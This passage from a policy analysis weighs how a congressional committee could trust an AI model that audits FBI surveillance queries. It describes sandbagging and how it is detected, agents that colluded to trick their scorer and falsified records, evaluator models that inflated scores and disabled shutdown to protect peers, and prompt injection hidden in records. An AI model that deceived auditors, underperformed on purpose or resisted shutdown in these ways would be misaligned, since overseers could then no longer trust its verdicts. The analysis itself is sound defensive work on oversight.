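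Buying models from several makers reduces dependence on any one of them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government staff could use different companies' models to check each other's work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that the tools used to test a model should come from someone other than its maker. These measures would not help much if all the makers wanted to please the same customer.

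For a first audit, an established open-weight model from a maker the committee trusts is probably the best choice, provided it judges sample justifications nearly as well as the best closed model. If the closed model is much better, the committee should use it and insist that the committee's examiners get access to the weights.

### The agency's chance to rehearse

Open weights let both sides examine the auditor, but they also let the agency test justifications on an identical copy. Suppose a weak justification has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time somebody rewords it. After 50 attempts, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one version has passed. A script could make those attempts in minutes, and the FBI's log would contain only the version that passed.

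Closed weights give less protection than they appear to, because the FBI only needs to be able to query the model to rehearse. If the committee chose a popular commercial model, FBI staff could probably use the same one at work or at home. The FBI could then practise on a model that the committee could not examine. Having the weights would make the search for a misleading wording more efficient, but the FBI might obtain those too. The model has to run on the FBI's premises, where an attack on the enclave might expose its weights, so after the first audit the committee should assume that the FBI could have a copy.

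Hiding the prompt or using a model that the vendor supplies to nobody else would make rehearsal less accurate. But even with an exclusive model, a justification that fooled a similar model might fool this one too.

The committee needs to know whether the model would hide violations, and finding out requires a deep examination of the weights. The FBI mainly worries about leaks and false accusations. Limiting the answers the model may give addresses leaks, and appeals address false accusations. The FBI could therefore do without its own copy of the weights, and the committee could give them only to its examiners. These examiners would check the model for known backdoors, which Shumailov and colleagues assume somebody has done before two parties rely on the model.

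The committee could also wait until the FBI had completed the year's records before choosing a model, preferably one released after the last search. The fingerprints in the committee's ledger would expose any later rewording. FBI staff could not have tested their wording on a model that did not yet exist. They could have practised on its predecessors, which may share some of its weaknesses, but they would not have known whether the same wording would work on the new model.

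Waiting would delay the findings, because examining a new model might take months. It also would not stop a maker from planting a trigger phrase and telling Office A about it in advance. The committee could make that harder by choosing at random among models from different makers.

### Who should examine the auditor

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI models is in the executive branch, which also runs the agencies under audit. The NSA, for example, is equipped to look for hidden loyalties in a model, but that same model might later be used to audit the NSA.

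Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe this conflict of interest in their essay for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. They expect executive agencies to look hard for a model's loyalty to its maker or to a foreign state, because that would harm the executive. These agencies have no such reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself.

The executive also has considerable influence over AI companies. It signed defence agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. It controls export licences for chips, brings antitrust cases and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. Dillingham and colleagues argue that officials might never need to ask for a favour, since companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. They point out that the access an official needs to test a model can also be used to shape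 it.

There is no evidence that the US executive branch has had a secret loyalty put into a model. As a precedent for political pressure on technology companies, Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's efforts to get social media platforms to remove posts about the pandemic. An appeals court found that this probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

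They propose an evaluator that answers to Congress. It could be part of GAO, a new body or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until 1995. It would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, and would report the results to Congress and publish them where possible.

One of their supporting arguments, that companies might welcome the evaluator, is too optimistic. It assumes that a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that somebody would detect it. The experiments on narrow loyalties and unreliable backdoors suggest that an examiner could easily miss one. An evaluator would still make tampering riskier, but a company could not honestly promise that the tampering would fail.

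If the evaluator moved to Congress, the majority there might also be tempted to seek an auditor that was harsh on a president from the other party and gentle on one from its own. Banerjee and Aarne warn that official judgements about political bias can easily become politicised. The Comptroller General's long fixed term offers some protection, and having both parties choose the examiners would add more. The evaluator should also be unable to change the weights, so that it could not use its access to shape the auditor.

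Expertise is a more immediate problem. GAO has been losing technology staff, while the executive has IARPA's research and the NSA's specialists. The evaluator could use the executive's tools without relying on the executive's conclusions, and IARPA has already shared data from its programme with outside researchers. The NSA could also examine the model. Congress could take an NSA warning about a backdoor seriously, because congressional examiners could check it, but should give little weight to an NSA assurance that the model had no backdoor.

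Vendors may hesitate to help Congress for the same reasons that Dillingham and colleagues give for distrusting the executive. A company with a large defense contract might not want to give its weights to people investigating the Defense Department. A statute should therefore give the evaluator a right of access to the weights, and the committee should refuse to use any closed model whose maker resists that access.

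Independent researchers can start some of this work before Congress acts by testing the commercial models that congressional offices use, as Dillingham and colleagues recommend. The results would apply to a classified audit only if the audit used the same weights, so the committee would need a new examination if the vendor had since updated the model or the FBI had trained it further on its own files.

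## Deliberate underperformance and collusion

An auditor could still miss violations even if a committee's examiners found nothing wrong with its weights. Suppose it reports 70 of the roughly 111 improper searches in the earlier example. It may have missed the other 41 because it misinterpreted the rules, or it may have identified them as violations and answered "compliant" anyway, and the committee would see the same answer in both cases.

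If the auditor misses violations because it cannot recognise them, a clearer prompt or a better model may solve the problem. If it can recognise them but does not report them, the committee should stop using it, recheck its past findings and ask who benefited from the omissions.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that it is hard to detect because often nobody knows how well the model could have done. Somebody might train it into an auditor as a hidden objective, but it could also arise by accident. For example, a company that trains its model not to openly refuse tasks may end up with one that accepts them and does them badly.

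Most research on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, looks at models that might hide dangerous abilities during tests. An auditor protecting an agency would instead perform well in tests and badly on real records, so a high test score would not rule this out. There is little evidence of sandbagging in ordinary use. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that it had found none in records of its past tests, although some models had recognised that they were being tested.

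### Trying to catch a model that holds back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the institute ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that these models could do better. The other three were honest, though two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. A second team had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming without knowing how they had been trained.

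One sandbagging model, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker one. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8, which looked like an ordinary mistake. When given the password, it correctly answered 11.

The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading the models' replies, trying different prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. They classified only one model correctly. They were more than 90 per cent confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to use. The probes gave better evidence, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

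The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. Cedar's scores jumped after it was trained on a single correct example, and this exposed it as a sandbagger. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that the same method would have exposed the other sandbagger if the example had come from the task on which it was underperforming. Some honest models also improved, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. With so few models and one team of investigators, the contest cannot give a general detection rate.

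A committee's examiners could retrain a copy of the auditor on a few justifications that cleared lawyers had already judged. Suppose training on one example raised the share of violations it caught from 63 to 95 per cent. The examiners would not know whether the model had been underperforming deliberately or had just learned the rule from the example. In either case, they could use the retrained copy after examining it and recording its new fingerprint. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution, because it was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

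Other successful methods also need access to the weights. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the internal calculations of eleven sandbagging models and recovered 94 to 101 per cent of their hidden performance, matching the results of further training. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that many earlier test models were easy to unlock, so a method that worked on them might fail on a more resistant one.

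An examiner who sees only the replies has weaker options. Asking the model directly is unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several honest models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. One model falsely confessed on three questions and another on six, while three others made no false confessions. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only sometimes. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites tests in which leading models sandbagged undetected by a monitor reading their reasoning 16 to 36 per cent of the time.

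*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that clinicians use to detect people faking an impairment. Somebody who does not know the answers to a series of two-way choices should get about half right by guessing, so somebody who does much worse probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

An examiner could show the auditor 100 pairs of invented searches, one lawful and one improper, and ask which was improper. A model that guessed would have about a one in 25,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer right. A score that low would show that the model could tell the searches apart, although it might have misunderstood the rule and applied it backwards. A normal score would prove nothing. When researchers told small models to underperform, the models mostly favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers.

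### Officials who influence the people behind the auditor

Officials could corrupt an audit without the AI's cooperation by pressuring the people who make or run it. The previous section covered pressure on the maker before the committee chooses a model. Officials could also pressure the operator, who installs and maintains the auditor and makes smaller decisions throughout the audit, such as when to apply an update and what to do with a record the software cannot read.

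The audit plan should settle as many of these decisions as possible in advance, so that attestation covers them. Committee staff from both parties should approve any later change. The operator's employees should not also work on the agency's contracts, and they should log every conversation with agency officials about the audit. These rules would not stop a determined conspiracy, but a human conspiracy needs several people to keep quiet, and any of them could report it to the committee.

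### AI agents that write the records

An FBI analyst might soon ask an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using other software, to draft a justification and send it for approval. The auditor would then be reading another AI system's work. If the FBI rewarded its drafting agents whenever a justification passed the audit, training could teach them, without anyone intending it, to write whatever the auditor accepts, even when the facts are weak. The law should forbid agencies from using the auditor's verdicts to train or select drafting agents.

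AI agents can also work together to deceive whatever is checking them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack.

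OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Each agent's instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness in its target program. Many tasks were impossible under that restriction, so the agents worked together to trick the system that scored them. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the group.

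The agents believed that a model would check the records of their work for rule violations, and they put a great deal of effort into defeating this check, although OpenAI was not running one. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained falsified entries, all apparently small-scale experiments.

Several conditions made this possible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which ran for days. They could all write to the same storage, and the impossible tasks gave many of them the same reason to cheat. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody told the agents to form a group, but an OpenAI researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

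An auditor inside an enclave would have much less opportunity to do this, because it would judge one search at a time, keep no memory and send out only the permitted answers. The FBI's drafting agents might have shared storage, long-running tasks and a common interest in getting searches approved. The incident therefore raises more concern about the agents that write the records than about the auditor.

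The FBI could reduce the risk by keeping drafting agents apart and accepting "there are not enough facts for this search" as a successful result. It should also require the analyst to check and sign each justification. The agents should have no way to alter the log. METR found no case where an agent managed to rewrite its earlier records, though it could not rule this out. The committee's fingerprints would expose later changes, but not an entry an agent falsified from the start.

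### An auditor related to the agents it checks

METR's investigation had a weakness that an AI audit could share. The investigators had about 1,300 records to read, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. METR did not catch its analysis agents lying, but said the investigation was "not robust" to that possibility.

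The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a program and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the omission was intentional, but the account would have misled a legislator who read nothing else.

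A committee would face the same difficulty if one company supplied both the FBI's drafting agents and the auditor. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own work too favorably. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve computer code it had written after following malicious instructions. The bias was weaker when another model or a person had done the work. The committee should therefore avoid using the same model, or a closely related one, to write justifications and audit them.

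Models sometimes protect other models as well. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked a model to evaluate a second model that would be shut down if it scored poorly. Without being told to protect the second model, evaluators inflated scores to keep it running, and some disabled the shutdown mechanism. Some changed the scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

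*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the researchers' own paper, reports such behaviour in all eight models they tested. It was strongest towards models that had previously cooperated with the evaluator, reaching rates of 99 per cent. The researchers do not know the cause, but suggest that the models may have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly.

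Prompts can strongly affect the results of experiments like these. Google DeepMind found that models' attempts to preserve themselves almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of achieving a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Even so, the scenarios made it obvious that an honest score would lead to the other model being shut down, and an FBI query log would rarely contain such a cue.

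The committee can keep the auditor from learning whether an AI agent wrote the justification or whether the FBI might withdraw that agent after a bad finding. The auditor needs the facts, the approval and the rule, but not these details, which a program could remove before the audit. This would not be a complete solution, because a model may recognise its own writing style.

### Instructions hidden in the records

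A language model receives both its instructions and the records it must judge as text, so it can treat text in a record as an instruction. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. An agency might try it because its own staff write the records. Hiding an instruction in a justification would be much easier than forging an attestation or corrupting a vendor, and one frightened manager could do it without the agency's leaders knowing.

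To catch attempts to influence the auditor, an ordinary program and a separate model could first check each justification for text that seems addressed to a machine rather than to the lawyer approving the search. The auditor could then judge the record with and without the suspicious passage. If the passage contains no facts about the search but removing it changes the verdict, a person should read the file.

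Random human checks would also help. If somebody hid instructions in 41 records, all of which passed, and cleared reviewers read a random tenth of everything that passed, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 41.

A suspicious passage would not prove wrongdoing by anyone at the FBI, because an analyst might have quoted a foreign target's email that contained instructions aimed at some other AI system. The reviewer should establish who added the text and why, with help from the FBI's login records, before the committee accuses anyone.

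Planting such instructions should carry a much heavier penalty than an ordinary paperwork error. Congress could make it a crime to do so knowingly, as it would for falsifying a record, and count the search as a violation even if the facts justified it. Lawyers from outside the FBI could then recheck every search the employee's office ran that year. The recheck would deter managers as well as employees, since a manager trying to hide a few bad searches would risk having the lawyers read all of them.

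### Whether three auditors are better than one

Using several models from different makers may protect against both mistakes and collusion, but it helps less if the models tend to miss the same violations. If three auditors each miss 10 per cent of violations independently, and any one of them can raise a flag, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of violations. But if similar training makes all three miss the same 5 per cent, at least 5 per cent go undetected.

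Measurements suggest that the second case is more realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is fairly close to deciding whether the stated facts support a search. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth as

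*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 per cent. The items included many on which people disagree, and newer models may do better, but borderline justifications are likely to divide lawyers too.

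Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a much larger panel of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, though with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17. Chen also shows that comparing models two at a time can badly underestimate how often they all fail together.

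Choosing different makers helps less than one might expect. Suppose two auditors have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one test, which used readings of the models' internal calculations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two auditors each missed 10 per cent of cases, choosing them from different families would reduce the share that both missed from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. In the test itself, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and a second method showed no improvement.

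Using models from different companies does not guarantee different training either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. They also found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, so a committee that chose the three best auditors might get three with similar weaknesses.

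The rule for combining verdicts also matters. The table uses the earlier figures of 111 violations among 7,413 searches, with each auditor missing 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of lawful searches. In the column for shared misses, all three auditors miss the same 5 per cent of violations, and the rest of their misses are independent.

| Rule | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 5% are shared | Missed if one auditor deliberately flags nothing | Lawful searches flagged |
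|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 11 | 11 | 111 | 146 |
| Any one of three can flag | About 0 | 6 | 1 | 429 |
| Two of three must agree | 3 | 6 | 21 | 9 |

The last column assumes that all three auditors are honest and that their false alarms are independent. Shared false alarms would narrow the difference between the two rules for three auditors.

Letting any auditor raise a flag is a much better defence against sandbagging than requiring a majority, because one model can expose a violation that the others ignore. If two of the three were sandbagging, the third would still catch about 90 per cent of violations, while the majority rule would catch none. But the any-flag rule produces many more false alarms. It would also let a single model leak information through its choice of which lawful searches to flag, whereas under a majority rule two models would have to cooperate.

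The committee could get most of both benefits by separating the decision to review a file from the decision to report it. A flag from any auditor would send the file to two cleared reviewers in the FBI's building, one chosen by each party, and only violations they confirmed would go to the committee. At half an hour per file, about 540 flagged searches would take each reviewer nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

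The reviewers' decisions could also reveal sandbagging. If an auditor caught 90 per cent of violations in testing but only 60 per cent of those that the reviewers later confirmed, the committee should ask why. The real cases might be harder, but the other two auditors would have faced the same ones, so a large gap for only one model would be good reason to suspend and examine it.

This comparison cannot expose a violation that all three missed. Checking a random sample of the searches that passed would help only a little. If six violations remained among nearly 6,900 such searches, a sample of 300 would have less than a one-in-four chance of including any. Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The committee could ask each auditor whether a justification contains enough facts and, separately, whether it contains too few. An auditor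 that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them, and if two auditors answer yes to both for the same file, they are wrong on the same question.

In their illustration, two models both accept 10 false statements out of 100, and the contradiction check exposes six of them. It misses the other four because at least one of the models gives consistent but wrong answers. It would miss even more if the models rarely contradicted themselves. The check would still give the reviewers a better starting point than a random sample, and it would not require the FBI to release more information.

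## Testing the auditor from outside

A committee that cannot examine the auditor's weights or read most of the FBI's records can still test the auditor on cases whose answers the committee already knows. It can also have people re-check a random sample of the auditor's verdicts, and it can run the same records through a second model. The calculations below treat each of the FBI's 7,413 US-person queries as one record and assume, as before, that 1.5 per cent of them broke the rules.

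### Planting violations among the real records

If the committee mixes 59 planted violations into the records and the auditor reports all of them, the committee can be 95 per cent confident that the auditor reports at least 95 per cent of real violations. This share is the auditor's sensitivity. An auditor with sensitivity *s* catches all *n* plants with probability *s*<sup>*n*</sup>, and 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05, so an auditor with sensitivity below 95 per cent would catch all 59 less than one time in twenty.

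A good auditor can easily fail this test. One that catches 99 per cent of violations would miss at least one of the 59 plants about 45 per cent of the time. The committee could allow for this by using 93 plants and accepting one miss, or 124 and accepting two. Either result would support the same claim. The committee has to choose the number beforehand, because the result would not support the claim if it kept adding plants until the score looked good.

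The best planted test records would probably be real, lawful records with one fact changed. A lawyer could delete the approval, alter a letter in the search term, or remove the sentence that connects a phone number to a foreign power. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test OpenAI models. They took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

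The lawyers should also edit some records in ways that leave them lawful, so that signs of editing do not reveal a violation. They should avoid using an AI model to write the planted records if FBI staff write the real justifications. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. All six rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of their style.

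The FBI would never need to see the plants. The committee would encrypt them so that only the secure enclave could read them, and publish a fingerprint of the set in advance. Once the FBI's records had passed the usual fingerprint check, a program inside the enclave would shuffle the plants in among them. After the audit, it would separate the verdicts on the plants from the real finding. The extra lawful records would prevent the FBI from using the length of the run to work out how many plants there were.

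The people who write the plants need security clearances and access to genuine FBI records, since they have to copy the FBI's abbreviations and habits. Two lawyers, one chosen by each party, could do the work with help from a former FBI analyst. Nobody currently at the FBI or the vendor should take part.

Plants would also let the lawyers check how the auditor reasons, because they could read its full reasoning on each one. The auditor's explanations of real verdicts have to stay secret, but the lawyers already know everything in the records they altered. They might find that the auditor caught a missing approval for the wrong reason.

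### Having people re-check the verdicts

With 95 per cent sensitivity, the auditor would flag about 106 of the 111 violations in the FBI's records. A 2 per cent false-positive rate would add the 146 false alarms from the earlier example. Only 42 per cent of its 252 flags would be actual violations, so a committee that announced 252 violations would be reporting more than twice the true number.

The share of flags that are real falls as the FBI's behaviour improves. If only 0.5 per cent of searches broke the rules, the same auditor would produce about 35 real flags and 148 false ones, so 19 per cent of its flags would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent would help more than raising the sensitivity. At the original violation rate, that cut would leave about 37 false flags, and 74 per cent of the flags would be real. The cleared reviewers' decisions on the flagged files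 would also give the committee a good estimate of the false-positive rate.

The roughly 7,160 records that the auditor passed are harder to check. If reviewers read a random 300 of them and find no violations, about 70 could still remain, because a sample of that size would miss all 70 about 5 per cent of the time. Adding those 70 to the 106 that the auditor found gives 176, so this sample alone would show only that the auditor had caught at least 60 per cent of the violations.

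To rule out even six remaining violations with the same confidence, reviewers would have to read about 2,800 records. At half an hour each, that would take one person about 35 weeks. The planted test gives a much tighter figure for far less work, but the figure holds only if the plants resemble real violations. The random sample of real records doesn't need that assumption.

The committee could get more from 300 records by sampling only searches that returned information. Only 28 per cent of the FBI's US-person queries in 2025 returned any Section 702 information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. An improper search that found nothing usually does less harm than one that opened somebody's messages. If the reviewers drew all 300 records from the 2,000 or so passed searches that returned something, and found no violations, at most about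 18 violations could remain in that group, but the committee would learn nothing about the other passed searches.

As with the sampled proofs, the FBI should commit to the verdicts before the sample is drawn. Each party on the committee could then supply a random number, and a program could combine the two to select the sample, so neither the FBI nor either party alone could control which records are chosen. The FBI should learn which records were chosen only when the reviewers open them. By then the auditor would have finished, so it could not treat those records differently.

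Reviewers might read less carefully if they knew the auditor had passed a file. They should therefore receive passed and flagged records shuffled together, without the verdicts, plus a few planted records to measure how often they make mistakes. If reviewers recognised only 80 per cent of the violations they read, finding none in a sample of 300 would be consistent with up to about 88 violations instead of 70.

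The reviewers need clearance for Section 702 data and direct access to the FBI's files. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the department's own lawyers lack direct access and often have to ask FBI staff for more information. Asking an analyst for missing paperwork also gives the analyst a chance to improve it.

The FISA court has set a precedent for sampling real searches. When it approved surveillance of drug traffickers in April 2025, it ordered the government to provide random samples of searches with their written justifications and results, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The court still depends on the government to draw those samples honestly.

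Justice Department lawyers have also sampled searches that FBI staff had marked as not being about Americans. In a random sample of 498 searches from across the bureau, they found four violations, two of which were mislabelled searches about Americans. In larger reviews of particular offices, they found 149 violations among 10,667 searches, but one employee looking for junk messages committed 43 of those violations. Another employee, who relied on outdated guidance, made 37 of the 66 mislabelled searches found in all these reviews.

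Violations can therefore cluster, so the committee should sample searches from across the whole bureau rather than from a few offices. When reviewers find a violation, they should check that employee's other searches. They should also separately sample searches labelled as foreign, because the 7,413 records do not include mislabelled ones.

### Running the records through a second model

A second model could judge all 7,413 records again in a few hours. It should come from a different maker and follow the same audit plan without access to the first model's verdicts. The committee should choose it only after the FBI has committed to those verdicts. The technicians who load it need permission to enter the room but not to read any files. Cleared reviewers would read the records on which the models disagreed.

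The overlap between the two models can also suggest how many violations both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose reviewers confirm 106 violations flagged by each model, of which 101 are the same. If the models' errors are independent, the estimated total is

106 × 106 / 101 ≈ 111

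The two models have flagged 111 different violations between them, so probably almost none remain.

This estimate is too low if the models miss the same kinds of violation, as models from different makers often do. Suppose neither can recognise 11 of the 111 violations. If each catches 95 of the other 100 and they have 90 in common, the formula gives 95 × 95 / 90, or about 100. The committee would think it had found everything when 11 violations remained. Reviewers can read the specific files on which the models disagree, but should treat agreement as only weak evidence that both are right.

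The FBI's internal audit office and the Justice Department's lawyers have been double-checking US-person queries in much the same way. The lawyers say that their reviews are independent, but they look at the FBI office's worksheet before contacting an employee, to avoid asking the same questions twice. This saves staff time but could lead the lawyers to repeat the FBI office's mistakes. The inspector general thought that having two offices review every query might waste effort, but duplicating the reviews takes very little effort when models do them.

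The committee also can't assume that people will keep checking every search, because the 2024 law required the Justice Department's full audit only until 20 April 2026 at the latest.

### What a perfect score can miss

Suppose the auditor cannot recognise one kind of violation, which makes up 1 per cent of the cases from which the committee draws its plants. A random sample of 59 plants would have a 55 per cent chance of including none of that kind, and the auditor could then get a perfect score. The committee would need 299 plants to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

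A realistic mix of plants would test some types of violation too few times. The Justice Department sorted its 127 violations into six types, and 18 involved too few facts to justify the search. In the same proportions, only about eight of the 59 plants would be of this type, the one that most needs the auditor's judgement. If the auditor caught all eight, that would show only that it catches at least 69 per cent of such violations. The committee should therefore use 59 plants for each type, or 354 in all, and report the six results separately.

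Even 354 planted cases would not cover a type of violation that nobody had thought of. The committee could reduce this risk by asking former analysts and civil liberties lawyers to invent cases from the published rules. The random sample that people review might also help, since a careful reader can notice something strange without being told to look for it.

None of these tests can find a search that is missing from the log. If 40 per cent of violations were never logged, the total would be about 185, including the 111 in the log. The auditor would still catch 106, which is 95 per cent of the logged violations but 57 per cent of the total.

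To look for such gaps, the committee could send testers to ordinary FBI terminals. They would run harmless searches in every way the software allows, write down each one and later check whether it appeared in the log. A tester who had tried the participants filter in 2023 would have found no entry. The testers should search for their own email addresses, so that the test would not expose anyone else's messages.

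These testers would need clearances, FBI accounts and a plausible reason to be at the bureau. One or two senior officials would have to know about the test, but the office that runs the search system should not. Staff of the Justice Department's inspector general could carry it out, as long as the committee chose the searches and received the results directly. The FISA court should approve the plan in advance, because deliberately improper searches would break the rules even as part of a test.

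The FBI's logs have contained test entries before. The inspector general mentions 113 searches that were intentionally mislabelled as being about Americans during system updates and tests. The committee would need a sealed list of its own test searches so it could remove them from the final count.

### Whether the auditor can recognise a test

If the auditor can recognise every plant, it can report them all and hide the real violations, so every figure based on plants is meaningless. The committee needs to know how likely this is.

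Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live system, and turned the answers into a score. The models did much better than guessing. The chance that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best, so models released since may do even better.

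Models also notice tests without mentioning them. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of Claude Mythos Preview and found that in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behaviour tests, the model was considering that it might be in a test without saying so, according to hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely said they were being tested, but describes this as a minimum for how often they noticed, because a model may notice and not say so.

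Evaluators have already withheld results because models appeared to recognise their tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often said that it was being tested. Anthropic noted that the tests were many similar versions of three scenarios. A committee would make a similar mistake if it tested the auditor with 59 copies of the same missing approval.

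Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites research on Google's Gemini agents in which sabotage almost disappeared when the tests were more realistic and nudged the agents less.

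An auditor is probably easier to test than a general assistant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tests may be impossible to disguise because they put a model in high-stakes situations it would rarely face in real use. An auditor's real job is to look for violations in short records, so a test with a planted record gives it the same task it does in real use.

Cheating is also harder when the auditor cannot reliably tell planted violations from real ones. Suppose a dishonest auditor scores each violation on how much it looks like a plant, reports those above a threshold and hides the rest. To report 95 per cent of the plants, it has to set the threshold low enough that it also reports some real violations. The table assumes that the scores for plants and for real violations follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

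| Chance that a plant looks more suspicious than a real violation | Real violations it would report while catching 95% of plants |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.89 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

At the top of the range Li and colleagues measured, an auditor could appear to catch 95 per cent of violations while reporting fewer than half of the real ones. If the committee could bring Li and colleagues' measure down to 0.60, the auditor would gain little by cheating. Making the planted violations more realistic may therefore help more than adding to their number.

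Before the audit, the committee should measure how well the auditor can recognise planted records by asking a copy of it to pick them out of a set that also contains real ones. The set should include real violations from past reviews, because otherwise the copy could identify the plants by looking for violations. For the same reason, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) included 10 sessions with real misbehaviour among the 30 real sessions it used for comparison.

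A dishonest auditor could pretend not to recognise the plants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest answers and that nobody has tested this assumption. The committee should therefore give the same set to several other models and a few experienced analysts. If any of them can pick out the plants, the auditor probably can too.

The test also has to run on the same system as the real audit. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a kind of misbehaviour they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because their simulation did not fully match the live system. Mixing the planted cases into the real audit, rather than running a separate rehearsal the week before, avoids this problem.

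### What covert tests of airport security achieved

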